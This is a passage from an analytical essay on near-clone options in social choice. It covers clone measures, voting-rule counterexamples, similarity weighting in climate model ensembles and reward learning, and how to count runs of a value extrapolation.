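Delemazure uses two measures of how far a pair of options is from being exact clones, and exact clones score zero on both. The first, α, is the share of voters who don't rank the pair next to each other. He calls such a pair α-deletion clones, because deleting those voters' ballots would leave exact clones. The second, β, is the average number of swaps between neighbouring options needed to bring the pair together on a ballot, which equals the average number of options that voters place between them. He calls such a pair β-swap clones.

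The measures can disagree sharply. In Delemazure's example, ten voters rank a hundred candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a2, a1, a3, then the others |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3, then the others |
| 1 | a1, a3, a100, then the others, with a2 last |

Only one voter separates a1 from a2, so α is 0.1. But that voter puts 98 candidates between them, so β is 9.8. Four voters separate a1 from a3, each by a single candidate, so both α and β are 0.4. The closest match to a1 is therefore a2 under α but a3 under β.

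A large β alongside a small α for two endpoints is a warning, because the few delegates who rank them far apart may have noticed a real difference, such as the effect of a slightly different discount rate on the distant future.

*Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, which is the largest number of outside options that any voter places between members of the group. In the example, it is 98 for a1 and a2 but 1 for a1 and a3.

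Whether a score is low depends on the number of options. A ballot with m options has m − 1 neighbouring pairs out of m(m − 1)/2 pairs in total, so the average α over all pairs is always (m − 2)/m. The average β is always (m − 2)/3. With four options these averages are 0.5 and 0.67, so a pair scoring 0.4 on both is only somewhat closer than average. With a hundred options the averages are 0.98 and 32.7, and the same scores indicate a very close pair.

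Like Tideman's definition, all three measures depend only on ballots. Measures based on content belong to a different approach, which the next section covers.

### Removing either copy

Delemazure first asks whether any rule can meet Tideman's two conditions for near-clones as well as exact ones. No rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can do so, however small α is. His proof needs just three options, shown here with 101 delegates:

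| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | a, b, c |
| 50 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Every delegate ranks b next to c, so those two are exact clones. Only the last delegate separates a from b, so they are near-clones with an α of 1/101. In pairwise contests, a beats both b and c by 51 to 50, and c beats b by 51 to 50. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, its near-clone b should win once a leaves the list. But c beats b.
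- If b wins, its clone c should win once b leaves. But a beats c.
- If c wins, its clone b should win once c leaves. But a beats b.

Replacing each 50 with a larger number n reduces α to 1/(2n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. With three options, at most one can come between the other two, so β equals α and the proof covers both measures.

This is less damaging than it sounds. Option b is a compromise between opposites, and the proof relies on requiring b to win whenever a winning neighbour is removed. Delemazure himself thinks it may be too much to ask that a near-clone that some voters rank last always replace a removed winner.

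The contradiction also depends on very close contests. If u1 beats k by 60 to 40 and nine delegates rank k between u1 and u2, then u2 still gets at least 51 votes against k, because the other 91 delegates rank both variants on the same side of k. So when a family has a comfortable lead over its only rival, either member can be removed and the other will still win.

### Removing only one of them

Delemazure's weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing which outside options win or whether one of the pair wins. This rules out mutual spoiling, where each near-clone would win without the other but both lose when both are present. It still allows one-way spoiling, where x would win if y were removed, but y would lose if x were removed.

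Even so, with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all fail this requirement for every α and β above zero. Here is Delemazure's example for instant runoff, again with 101 delegates:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 24 | a, b, c, d |
| 24 | b, a, c, d |
| 24 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four delegates separate a from b. On the full list, d has the fewest first places and goes out first. Its 24 ballots move to a, then c goes out, and a beats b by 75 to 26.

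If b leaves the list, two of its ballots pass to d instead of a. That gives d 26 first places to c's 25, so c is eliminated first. c's ballots then move to d, which beats a by 51 to 50. If a leaves instead, d beats b by the same score. A member of the pair wins only when both are on the list, so this is teaming, even though the rule is immune to teaming when clones are exact.

The example for ranked pairs and Schulze works differently. With 100 delegates, 13 of whom separate a from b, the margins are:

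| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| a beats b | 80 |
| b beats c | 12 |
| c beats a | 8 |
| a beats d | 4 |
| d beats b | 2 |
| c and d | tie |

Ranked pairs keeps a over b and b over c, so it discards c over a, and a wins. Without b, c's victory over a stands and c wins. Without a, b loses to d, and d wins. The Schulze method gives the same three results. Exact clones couldn't help each other win this way, because each outside option would have the same margin against both. With more delegates, a smaller share of them needs to separate the pair to produce the same margins, and 13 in a thousand would be enough.

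Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule meets the weaker requirement with four or more options. The qualifier "sensible" is needed because My Favourite Theory meets the requirement for any pair of options, similar or not. It follows a single ballot, so removing an option that the ballot doesn't rank first never changes the result.

There are better results for short lists. With three options, instant runoff meets the weaker requirement if α is at most one third and the full list has a single winner. It can fail only if the outside option is eliminated first, in which case that option has at most a third of the first places. At most another third of the delegates rank it between the near-clones. Against the near-clone that more of these delegates prefer, the outside option gains at most half of them, or a sixth of all the votes, so it can't get more than half the votes in total. Ranked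 pairs and Schulze meet the requirement for every pair when there are three options and a single winner, so their result has little to do with similarity.

It also helps if one option beats all the others. At most one of the near-clones can be that option, and a Condorcet rule will still elect the same option if the other near-clone is removed. Delemazure extends this to short cycles, using the Smith set, which is the smallest group of options that all beat everything outside the group. If the Smith set has at most three members and no contest is a tie, ranked pairs and Schulze still pass. He cites evidence that most large elections have an option that beats every other, and that the rest generally have a Smith set of no more than three. It is unknown whether extrapolated value systems would produce such simple majorities, since they might disagree about more things at once than voters in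 a typical election do.

### Evidence from real rankings

Delemazure also tested how often the rules fail on real ballots. He used the Scottish elections, 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges each, and 2,581 sets of rankings from an experiment with AI-written statements.

That experiment is the closest of the three to value extrapolation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that writes statements a group might jointly endorse. Members of small groups, typically of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. As Chooi and colleagues explain, the system then sampled 16 draft statements, predicted how every member would rank them, and kept the Schulze winner. It did this four times on the same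 opinions. The members ranked the four winners, and the Schulze method chose one from those rankings.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a clone-independent rule so that very similar statements would not split the vote. Such statements were likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes near-duplicates as a structural feature of generated language, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay, explains that their system excluded only exact repeats.

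Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these sets of rankings, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated rankings at random for five voters and four options. But the 36.5% figure doesn't measure how many statements were near-copies in content. If all five members rank four very different statements in the same order, each neighbouring pair counts as exact clones. Delemazure notes that many of the groups came close to such agreement. Similarly, 46% of skating competitions had exact clones because the judges largely agreed about who had skated best.

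In the Scottish elections, by contrast, ballot similarity did reflect a real resemblance between candidates. 99.4% of the pairs with an α of 0.2 or less were from the same party.

The next table shows how often Tideman's conditions held no matter which member of a pair was removed from the list. Near-clones here are pairs with α above 0 and at most 0.2.

| Rule | Statements: exact clones | Statements: near-clones | Statements: all pairs | Scottish elections: near-clones |
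|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 62% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% | 94% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 48% | 84% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% | 84% |

Delemazure describes these figures in the caption as the rates at which the rules "break" the conditions, but in the text he treats them as success rates. The 100% for instant runoff on exact clones can only be a success rate. In the skating data, all four rules succeeded every time on near-clones, mainly because most competitions had a clear winner.

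Instant runoff and ranked pairs thus kept much of their advantage when the clones were inexact, which is a reason to prefer them for endpoints too. The weaker requirement is less informative. On the statements, every rule met it for at least 90% of all pairs, and instant runoff failed it less often for pairs that nobody ranked together (3%) than for pairs with an α of 0.4 (5%). In pairs that nobody ranked together, one statement is often a clear loser, so removing it changes nothing.

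The exact percentages are a poor guide to a large extrapolation. In a group of five, an α of 0.2 means that one person, with a fifth of the votes, separated the pair. The tests also removed one option at a time, whereas an extrapolation might produce sixty near-copies of one endpoint. Nobody in the tests was trying to exploit the rules, but someone who could predict the delegates' rankings might search for a list like the ones in Delemazure's counterexamples.

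Groups of delegates may also separate the same options. If twenty runs stop at nearly the same value system and that system rates k between u1 and u2, all twenty ballots will probably put k there. α then jumps from 0 to 0.2, even though the twenty ballots express essentially one opinion.

Chooi and colleagues doubt that the Habermas Machine should ignore duplicates. Suppose it writes 99 neutral statements, which the voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% of voters prefer the insult, a clone-independent rule that follows the majority will choose it. Chooi and colleagues propose letting any group of voters block a statement if the group prefers a large enough share of the system's output to it. Larger groups need a smaller share, and a group with 49% of the voters needs more than 51%. In this example, the 49% who oppose the insult prefer the other 99% of the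 output, so they can block it. The number of similar statements therefore matters by design, and the fairness of the result depends heavily on whether the system that generates them is fair.

### Finding the families

One response to near-clones is to find them before the vote and treat each family as a single entry. How hard this is depends on how the near-clones differ from exact clones.

Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, look for "hidden clones", which are options that only some voters rank together. Their method takes every block of neighbouring options of a given size on each ballot and counts how many other ballots keep the same block together. This takes a few seconds for a few hundred voters and options. The options in a block may not be similar, though. In one of their examples, people outside Europe rank unfamiliar European cheeses together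 because they can't tell them apart.

Finding a group of near-clones is harder when every voter may place a few outsiders within the group. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that finding such a group of a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They also give an algorithm that works well when few outsiders are allowed. Dividing a whole list into a limited number of families is easy for exact clones, and for near-clones if each family has at most two members. The problem becomes NP-complete once families can have three.

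In approval voting, exact clones are options approved by the same voters. Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, found that dividing a list of options into families of clones is easy if the clones must be exact, but NP-complete if members may differ by even one voter. They also note that the roles of voters and options can be swapped, so the same methods can find families of delegates who approve similar things. Two unpopular options can look like near-clones even if nobody approves both. If one delegate in a hundred approves plan x and a different one approves plan y, the plans differ on only two ballots.

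A list of a few dozen endpoints might be short enough to search despite these results, but faster computers wouldn't determine where one family ends and the next begins. In a series of value systems with gradually rising discount rates, each system could be a near-clone of the next even though the first and last are very different. Someone has to choose a cutoff, and that choice could change the result of any method that merges families before voting.

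### Letting chances shift a little

Delemazure suggests that randomized rules might avoid such sudden changes. Under his proposal, removing a near-clone could change another option's chance of winning only by an amount that depends on α or β. He leaves the idea for future work.

Random ballot already has this property for α. When x is removed, the only ballots whose top choice changes are those that ranked x first. If such a ballot ranked x next to y, then y was second and becomes its top choice. Outside options can therefore gain only from ballots that separate x and y, so the combined chance of the outside options rises by at most α. If random ballot is applied to the ballots in the instant-runoff example above, removing b raises the combined chance of c and d from 49/101 to 51/101. That increase of 2/101 is within the bound, since α is 4/101.

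Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, confirm that maximal lotteries ignore exact clones in elections with any finite number of voters. But maximal lotteries can't meet Delemazure's proposal, and neither can any other rule that ignores exact clones and always follows the majority between two options. The 101 delegates' rankings of a, b and c show why. Because b and c are exact clones, removing b must not change a's chance of winning. Without b, a beats c and is certain to win, so a must also be certain to win on the full list. Without a, c beats b and is certain to win. Removing a therefore raises c's chance from 0 to 100%, even though a and b are near-clones that only one delegate separates.

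A rule whose win probabilities shift only slightly must therefore sometimes let the minority win a 51 to 50 vote. Random ballot does so almost half the time, but it also lets the minority win a 99 to 1 vote 1% of the time.

A more limited protection is compatible with majority rule. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends maximal lotteries to cases with several possible sets of majority margins, and proves that adding weaker copies of an option doesn't change the result among the originals. A copy counts as weaker if it does no better than the original against any rival. This would stop the K side from gaining by listing an inferior k2, but it doesn't cover a pair like a and b in the ranked-pairs example, where a does better against one rival and b does better against another.

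## Can weighting by similarity stop near-duplicates counting twice?

An analyst can compare the endpoints and give each one less weight the more the others resemble it, instead of choosing a voting rule that ignores duplicates. Twenty near-copies of a value system then share roughly the weight of one. The weights can change gradually, without the sudden jumps that come from sorting endpoints into families. However, they depend on how the analyst measures similarity, they favour eccentric endpoints, and they discard most of the information about how many runs stopped in the same place.

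### Sorting endpoints into families

The simplest method puts two endpoints in the same family if the distance between them is below some cut-off. Every family gets the same weight, which its members share equally. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, consider this method but warn that its "hard" clusters may not behave smoothly.

Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the endpoints are u1, u2 and a distant k. If u1 and u2 are 0.99 apart, they form one family with half the total weight and tie with k. Increasing the distance between them to 1.01, a change hardly anyone would notice, splits them into two families that together have two thirds of the weight and outvote k.

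A cut-off can also join endpoints that have little in common, as in the earlier series of value systems with gradually rising discount rates. Suppose there are eleven, from 0% to 1% a year in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and the cut-off is 0.15 points. Each is within the cut-off of its neighbours, so all eleven form one family, with the same total weight as a single unrelated endpoint. If the analyst drops the middle value system, the chain splits into two families, which together have twice the weight of the unrelated endpoint, even though the group has lost a member.

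Requiring every pair of members in a family to lie within the cut-off would prevent such chains. But the analyst would then have to split the series somewhere, which would put some value systems only 0.1 points apart in different families.

### Weights that change gradually

Let the similarity of two endpoints be a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). An endpoint's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every endpoint on the list, including itself. If two of three endpoints are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the similarity of the first two is 0.8 instead, each gets a weight of 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

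| Similarity of the pair | Weight of each member | Weight of the lone endpoint | Pair's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 57% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

The pair's share now rises smoothly as its members move apart. For example, the formula e^(−(d/D)²) turns a distance d into a similarity, where the radius D sets how quickly similarity fades. Chains also cause less trouble. If D gives neighbouring discount rates a similarity of 0.8, the eleven value systems have a combined weight of 3.37. Dropping the middle one lowers this to 3.34, whereas dropping it under the cut-off doubled the group's weight.

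Copies can still do some harm within a family of similar endpoints. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8, so each weighs 0.56, and someone enters A ten times. The ten copies of A together weigh 0.93, and B's weight falls to 0.11. The combined weight of A and B drops slightly, from 1.11 to 1.04, so the pair gains no influence relative to other endpoints. But B loses four fifths of its influence to A, which is only partly similar to it.

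### What climate scientists learned

Climate scientists have faced the same problem with collections of computer models. The CMIP5 archive contains simulations from more than 25 institutions, some of which submitted several versions of one model. Earlier climate assessments treated every model's projection as equally likely, a practice called "model democracy". *ClimateSet* (2023), a dataset for machine learning, includes one model with up to 97 simulations and others with only one, so training on all the simulations equally would heavily skew the results.

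In *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017) designed weights for a US government climate assessment. They measured the distance d between two models by comparing their simulated climates over North America on twelve variables, such as average rainfall and the temperature of the coldest night. They applied the inverse-similarity formula, with similarity decreasing as e^(−(d/D)²).

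To choose the radius D, they looked at models whose relationships they already knew. If an institution had submitted n close variants, each should get a weight of about 1/n, and a model with no known relatives should keep a weight near 1. The radius they settled on gave these results:

| Model | Variants | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM | 3 | 0.35 to 0.38 | 1.09 |
| MIROC-ESM | 2 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
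| GISS-E2 | 4 | 0.37 or 0.38 | 1.51 |
| HadCM3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| inmcm4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A single radius could not suit every family, and the four GISS variants together still count as one and a half models. The distances may also reflect relationships that are not apparent from the models' names. For example, ACCESS1-0 uses the atmosphere component of the HadGEM2 models, and its weight is only 0.60.

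Sanderson and colleagues multiplied each of these weights by a skill weight, which was higher for models that better reproduced the observed climate. The combined weights changed the average projections only slightly, partly because the effects of skill and uniqueness tended to offset each other.

Near-duplicates also complicated the test of whether skill weights improve forecasts. The team withheld one model, treated its future climate as the truth, and tried to predict it from the others. A close relative of the withheld model would predict it well and make the method look better than it was, so the team first removed such relatives. Skill weighting then reduced the error by 9–10% at the best setting. Testing an aggregation rule by holding back some runs of an extrapolation requires the same precaution.

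In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) expected equal weighting to make poor use of the available information. They said it remains common because scientists have no easy alternative and haven't agreed on a better one.

### Why reward learning counts duplicates

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a question and say which they prefer. A program uses many such comparisons to give every answer a score, called its reward, and the developers then train the model to produce answers with high rewards.

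The usual method assumes that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) and r(y) are the rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The program looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

If every pair of answers is compared equally often and each answer's reward can be adjusted freely, this ranks answers as the Borda rule does. Raising an answer's reward makes the model predict more wins for it, which improves the fit if the answer actually wins more often than predicted and worsens it if not. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by average win rate against the other answers, which is the Borda score divided by the number of comparisons.

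In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also note that many developers first replace the annotators' judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict. This turns the method into Copeland's rule, which can also be manipulated by adding clones.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show how Borda's weakness carries over. Their example has three answers and three groups of annotators. The largest group, with 40% of the annotators, tends to prefer a to b to c. Another 30% tend to prefer c to a to b, and the last 30% prefer b to c to a. Adding an exact copy of c changes the average win rates, which here count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win:

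| Answer | Three answers | With a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

Answer b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c 45% of the time. The copy of c therefore gives b another opponent it usually beats and gives a another it usually loses to, so b overtakes a. Halpern and colleagues point out that later training can turn even a small gap in rewards into a large difference in the language model's behavior.

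Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had already raised the issue in a 2024 position paper on social choice and AI alignment. Procaccia and colleagues report that the paper recommended independence of clones for methods that learn from human feedback, because a chatbot's answers may be very similar.

### Weighting answers by the space around them

Paraphrases of an answer are rarely identical, so they are harder to merge than exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues therefore use a distance between answers to define robustness to approximate clones. When a new answer is close enough to an existing one, a robust method must give the two nearly the same reward, and adding the new answer must not change any existing answer's reward by more than a chosen tolerance. Some degree of closeness must guarantee this however small the tolerance is, though the required closeness may depend on which answers are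 already on the list. The requirement goes further than Tideman's because it covers every answer's reward, not just which answer wins.

Standard reward learning fails this test, as the copy of c shows. The proposed repair treats each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space in its Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other answer on the list. An answer in a crowded area has a small cell, so it gets little weight.

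In the paper's example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the answers are at three of its corners. A near-copy of the answer at (1, 1) then appears at (0.9, 1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not listed | 0.395 |
| (1, 1) and its near-copy together | 0.375 | 0.42 |

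If all answers counted equally, the pair's joint weight would have risen from a third to a half. Here it rises only from 0.375 to 0.42.

The new method, the weighted estimator, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of both answers. It ranks answers by a weighted average win rate, in which beating an answer from a crowded area counts for less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards for any two answers differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between those answers.

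The weights serve the same purpose as the measure that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord proposed for the Borda rule, but come from distances. That measure could not prevent teaming when every delegate ranked an inferior copy k2 just below k1. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that annotators choose with some randomness. When two answers are almost identical, each beats the other about half the time, so adding k2 would barely help k1. A delegate produced by idealized reflection might notice every slight inferiority and always rank k1 above k2. The theorem would not apply to such delegates, and teaming could return.

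### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weights in a small experiment with answers to the request "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. Of these annotators, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance.

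One dataset had 1,000 comparisons among these topics. A second, also with 1,000 comparisons, added restaurants as a fourth topic that was a near-copy of food. The team trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results of 20 training runs.

With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. Art gained because 70% of the annotators preferred it to food, while only 40% preferred romance to food. With the weighted estimator, the average reward for each topic was roughly the same in both datasets.

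The experiment shows that near-copies can change what a reward model favours, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It used a single request, simulated annotators and instructions that forced the answers into separate topics. Each answer took part in only one comparison, although the theorem assumes plenty of data on every pair. Calculating the weights also required choosing a space. The main test used a cube in the space of numerical codes that represent the texts, but many points in that cube may not match any sensible answer. Romance also stayed on top when a narrower space was used.

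The theorem also assumes that each answer's reward can be adjusted separately, but a real reward model computes all rewards from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with simple models of this kind, an answer that every annotator prefers to another can still get the lower reward. Guarantees about clones might fail for similar reasons.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes avoiding rewards altogether and training language models towards maximal lotteries instead. As the earlier example of 101 delegates showed, near-copies can still change these lotteries abruptly, but the change may not matter much. Suppose answer y beats every rival, and someone adds a paraphrase that does equally well against those rivals but is preferred to y by 50.1% of annotators. The lottery switches entirely from y to the paraphrase, but the same kind of answer still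 wins.

### Axioms for sharing weight

Berriaud and Wattenhofer ask which properties any similarity weights should have. Their main application is benchmarks that combine many tasks into one score for an AI model. Each task then acts as a voter, so their work applies more directly to endpoints as delegates. Their main axioms are:

- Positivity: every item gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if items can trade places without changing any of the distances, they get equal weights.
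- Clone fairness: items that are very close together get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving every item slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of an item hardly affects items beyond a certain distance from it.

Locality is weaker than requiring a family's combined weight to stay nearly the same whenever near-copies join it, because locality lets weights shift among neighbours. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the stronger requirement, together with symmetry, would violate clone fairness. Suppose there is a distant endpoint o and a family made up of a, b1 and b2, with b1 and b2 much closer to each other than to a. Endpoint o gets half the weight and the family gets the other half. Within the family, a gets 1/4, while b1 and b2 get 1/8 each because they are near-copies. If the family shrinks while b1 and b2 remain much closer to each other than to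 a, the weights stay near these values, even when a is so close to b1 that clone fairness requires their weights to be nearly equal.

One construction satisfies all five axioms in Euclidean spaces, where distance is the ordinary straight-line distance in any number of dimensions. It assigns a vote to every point within a radius r of at least one item and splits that vote equally among the items within that radius. Suppose r is 1 and three endpoints lie on a line at 0, 0.1 and 5. The first two share almost all their votes and get 25.6% of the total each, while the third gets 48.8%. Under this construction, locality holds for items at least 2r away from the copy.

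The result does not extend to city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate. Under this distance, the construction can give unequal weights to symmetric items. The inverse-similarity formula uses only distances, so it always satisfies symmetry, but it violates locality. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8 and C is unrelated to both, C has 47.4% of the total weight. Adding an exact copy of A raises this to 47.6%, although locality requires it to stay the same. This violation is small, and the formula is much easier to compute than the construction.

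Berriaud and Wattenhofer also criticize the Voronoi weights. In the square, (1, 1) and its near-copy get weights of 0.025 and 0.395, which hardly treats near-clones fairly. As the copy moves closer along the edge, the original's weight shrinks towards zero, but if the two coincide exactly, they split their cell equally. This matters little for reward learning, because the two answers have nearly the same effect on the result and only their combined weight counts. It could matter more for delegates, because someone could take over a delegate's weight by entering a near-copy that votes differently on one crucial question.

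### Which distance?

All these methods need a measure of distance between endpoints, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. Endpoints could be close in their wording, in the principles they state or in the actions they recommend. Suppose P is a document that tells people to maximize total well-being, Q is the same document with "average" in place of "total", and R is a religious text that recommends the same actions as P in every case an analyst has checked. P's wording is closer to Q's, but P and R support the same plan and Q supports a different one.

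| What the distance compares | Similar pair | Weights of P, Q and R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | P and Q (similarity 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | P and R win, 1.5 to 0.5 |
| Principles | P and Q (similarity 0.5) | 0.67, 0.67, 1 | P and R win, 1.67 to 0.67 |
| Actions | P and R (similarity 1) | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | Tie, 1 to 1 |

Halpern and colleagues make the same point about reward learning. The weighted estimator reduces the need to find duplicates, but someone still has to specify when two answers count as close.

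The climate work suggests two ways to make the choice less arbitrary. An analyst can create duplicates, for example by rewording an endpoint several times, and choose a radius that gives each of n versions a weight of about 1/n. Combining many measures may also help. When Sanderson and colleagues compared models' skill over North America with their skill worldwide, rankings based on single variables matched poorly, but the combined scores had a correlation of 0.89. Neither step settles whether P is closer to Q or to R. Recommended actions seem the most relevant to a vote, since delegates affect the outcome only through what they support. But if distance is based on actions, delegates lose weight for agreeing, whatever led them to agree.

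### Eccentric endpoints

Weighting by similarity gives unusual endpoints more weight. Suppose 60 of 100 runs stop at U, 30 stop at K, and ten malfunction and stop at ten unrelated value systems. With equal weights, the malfunctioning runs have 10% of the vote. With inverse-similarity weights, U and K each have a total weight of 1 and the ten unrelated endpoints have a combined weight of 10, so the malfunctioning runs have 83% of the vote.

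Voronoi weighting can give outliers even more weight, because it depends on how much empty space surrounds each endpoint. If four endpoints lie at 0, 1, 2 and 6 on a line from 0 to 10, the one at 6 gets 60% of the weight. If the line runs to 100 and the endpoints stay in place, it gets 96%.

Climate scientists can counter this with skill weights. CMCC-CESM, one of the most distinctive models in the archive, had an independence weight of 0.98. But it reproduced the North American climate poorly, so its skill weight was 0.36 and its combined weight was 0.35. However, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that past climate data have not produced a clear ranking of the models, and that nobody has shown that success with past data implies skill in predicting the future.

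Value systems can't be compared with observations. An analyst could instead multiply the similarity weights by credences and exclude runs with identifiable errors, such as a false factual belief. This would remove obvious malfunctions, but the analyst would still have to judge which strange endpoints are mistakes and which are discoveries.

### Discarded frequencies

In the original example of a hundred runs, similarity weights turn U's 60–40 lead into a tie, because each family counts once. This is a problem only if the weights apply to delegates, since making sixty delegates share one vote erases their majority. Weighting plans is harmless because listing a plan sixty times adds no support for it.

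The climate scientists accepted this loss because the number of variants in an archive depends largely on what institutions choose to submit. In *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes explains that agreement between models indicates robustness only if the models are independent.

Sanderson and colleagues set the radius D at 0.48 times the distance between the best model and the observations, which also gave some protection to models that agreed because they were accurate. Two models that were as accurate as the best one and had unrelated errors would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the observations. Their similarity would be less than 0.001, so both would keep nearly full weight. An analyst cannot set the radius this way for value systems because there are no observations to measure against. The distances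 among sixty runs at U also cannot show whether the runs share a flaw or reached the same conclusion independently.

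## Should many runs reaching one endpoint count for more?

One vote per run gives U a majority of 60 to 40, and one vote per family gives a tie. Which rule is better depends on why an endpoint recurs. The sixty runs that reached U might be separate indications of what a person would value, but they might also reflect how someone picked the starting points or divided the computing time.

### Sixty more runs

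Suppose the operator of the hundred runs orders sixty more, all from starting points they know will lead to K. K now has 100 delegates to U's 60, so plan k wins, although nothing about the person has changed.

Choosing a clone-independent rule doesn't help, because Tideman's criterion covers extra options, not extra ballots. With only two options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all follow the majority and so switch to k. Random ballot lowers u's chance of winning from 60% to 37.5%.

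An honest operator can get a skewed count too. Suppose two outlooks of the same person each get 120 hours of computing. Runs from the first outlook take three hours each and end at U, while runs from the second take one hour each and end at K. The count is then 40 runs at U and 120 at K, only because runs from the second outlook are shorter.

### Four ways to count

| Method | Original hundred runs | After sixty more K runs |
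|---|---|---|
| One vote per run | U wins, 60 to 40 | K wins, 100 to 60 |
| One vote per distinct endpoint | Tie, 1 to 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| Weights fixed on starting points | U wins, 60% to 40% | U wins, 60% to 40% |
| One vote per person | Undecided, since there is one person | Still undecided |

The third row assumes that the starting points leading to U had 60% of the weight from the beginning. The hundred K runs then share the 40% that was previously divided among only the first forty.

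The case for counting every run is strongest when the runs are a random sample. The share that stop at U then estimates the chance that this person's reflection would lead there. A value system reached despite most changes in luck and order also depends less on accident than one reached only through a particular coincidence. The sixty extra runs are an objection to rigging the sample, and a defender can reply that the operator should fix the number of runs in advance and draw the starting points at random. More runs would then make the estimate more accurate without biasing it. If the true share is 60%, a hundred runs will usually give an estimate between 50% and 70%, and ten thousand will usually give one between 59% and 61%. But a random draw requires a probability for each starting point, and the defender hasn't explained where those probabilities come from.

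An endpoint can also be common for bad reasons. A value system may attract many runs because it is simple, flattering, or hard to give up once adopted. Counting each distinct endpoint once removes that advantage. It also avoids penalizing an endpoint because few runs found the argument for it, since a rare argument may be like a rare proof, which is valid even if most attempts miss it.

However, as with similarity weights, one malfunctioning run can have as much influence as ninety-nine sound ones. A defender can answer that the count only determines which value systems are considered, and that someone should then assign credences to them on their merits. But people who could do that reliably would have less need of an extrapolation.

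The third method gives each starting point a weight before any runs, then divides that weight among the endpoints in proportion to how many of its runs reach each one. Suppose a person's outlooks at twenty and at fifty each get half the weight. Of fifty runs from the younger outlook, forty stop at U and ten at K. Of fifty from the older outlook, twenty stop at U and thirty at K. U's weight is then ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%. Another hundred runs from the older outlook, divided in the same proportions, would bring the raw counts for U and K to 100 each, but U would still have 60% of the weight.

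This defeats the operator's trick, but people now have to argue about the weights, and the cloning problem can recur among the starting points. In the example, K wins if the older outlook gets more than three quarters of the weight. Someone could list that outlook three times, at fifty, fifty-one and fifty-two, and give every entry an equal share. The older outlook would then have exactly three quarters, and the vote would be a tie.

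Defenders of fixed weights have two replies. First, people can argue about the weights before anyone knows who will gain. Second, some ways of setting weights limit what anyone can gain by relisting the starting points. If every year of life counts equally, and each listed age stands for the years nearest to it, then adding fifty-one takes weight from fifty and fifty-two instead of increasing the total. Both replies are incomplete. Someone who can predict where a starting point leads can still choose weights that favor the endpoint they want, and a person might reasonably reject equal weights because they trust their judgment at fifty more than at twenty. The moral parliament also leaves the choice of weights unsettled, because Newberry and Ord take as given the credences that determine its seats.

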